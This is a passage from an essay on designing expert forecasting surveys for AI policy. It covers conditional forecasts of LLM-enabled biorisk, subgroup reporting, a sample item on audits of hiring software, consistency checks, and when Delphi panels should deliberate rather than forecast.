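Conditional forecasts can show what experts think a policy would achieve, if the organisers name the policy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters estimated the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if large language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. According to *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, when the experts assumed safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, their forecasts fell back close to the baseline.

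In the licence formula, p0 is 1.5 per cent and p1 is roughly 0.3 per cent. Multiplying the difference of about 1.2 percentage points by at least 100,000 deaths gives at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, which a legislator can weigh against the cost of screening. The forecasts are still hard to score, because both 0.3 and 1.5 per cent will look reasonable if 2028 passes without such an epidemic.

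Organisers can ask experts, for each recommendation, how likely a named government or company is to adopt it by a given date. They could then report, for example, that 98 per cent of experts want outside audits and that the median expert puts the chance of a federal law on them at 20 per cent.

Reporting by subgroup shows whether people with different interests agree. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compares the forecasts of academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. Pew's account of its canvassing gives respondents' occupations but only an overall yes-or-no split, so readers can't tell from it whether technology developers were more hopeful than professors. Subgroup reporting needs care in small panels, where a row for three industry members can reveal who said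 what.

The Pew question could be rewritten in this form. Ethical principles are too broad for one item, so the version below covers a single practice, checking hiring software for discrimination.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Event and resolution criterion | On 31 December 2030, at least 100 companies on a list of 200 that use AI to screen job applicants will have published an independent audit of it for discrimination within the past year. The organisers publish the list in advance, and two named assessors check the companies' websites. |
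| Desirability | How desirable is this outcome, from 1 to 5? |
| Probability | What is the chance that it will happen? |
| Recommendation | Should US federal law require these audits? |
| Adoption probability | What is the chance that such a law will be in force by the end of 2028? |
| Conditional forecasts | What is the chance of the outcome if the law is in force by then? And if it is not? |
| Subgroup | What kind of organisation do you work for? |

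Organisers can check the answers against one another. Suppose an expert gives the law a 20 per cent chance of passing, and the outcome a 70 per cent chance with the law and 10 per cent without it. Her overall probability for the outcome should be 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 22 per cent. If she wrote 50 per cent, the organisers can ask her to reconsider. An expert can consistently support the law, believe that it would work and still expect the outcome not to happen.

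The gap between 70 and 10 per cent reflects more than the law's effect, because a hiring scandal would make Congress more likely to pass the law and would also push companies to commission audits on their own. Organisers who want to isolate the law's effect should ask experts to imagine that Congress passed it for unrelated reasons.

### Costs, and panels that should not forecast

The median respondent to the 2023 survey of AI safety practices finished up to fifty statements in 11 minutes. Asking five extra questions about each of fifty statements, at 20 seconds per question, would add about 83 minutes, and many busy experts would not reply. Turoff advised against asking for more than two ratings of any item, but suggested that organisers could ask further questions about the few items that proved significant. Organisers could also give each respondent a random share of the items, though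 a panel of twenty is too small to divide.

Precise items also leave out some ethical questions. A company could publish its audit every year and still use AI in ways that most people would call unethical. In the Pew canvassing, the social scientist danah boyd objected to treating ethics as a binary. The futurist Jamais Cascio gave the example of a care system that lies to patients with memory loss to spare them hearing again that a husband or wife has died. Whether a system should do that is among the most useful questions a panel could discuss, but it can't be settled by checking what happens in 2030.

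Some panels should only deliberate, particularly when nobody has yet listed the options. A panel asked for probabilities early may discard an unlikely proposal before anyone has worked it out. In 1970 the US Office of Emergency Preparedness and RAND ran a Delphi on civil defence in which, for some items, panellists circled "should" or "should not" and then wrote the strongest arguments they could for each side. The sponsor wanted the group's arguments, not a decision.

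Turoff noticed that people with strong views tend to assume at first that their opponents have misunderstood the problem. They explain it in the second round, and they begin to take the other side seriously only in the third, when their opponents still disagree. A one-round survey misses this change, however precise its questions.

Turoff also found that votes on policy items are very sensitive to wording, so a deliberative panel's report should lead with the options and the arguments on each side. If the organisers include vote shares, they should print the exact wording next to them and state that they did not ask the panel what would happen.
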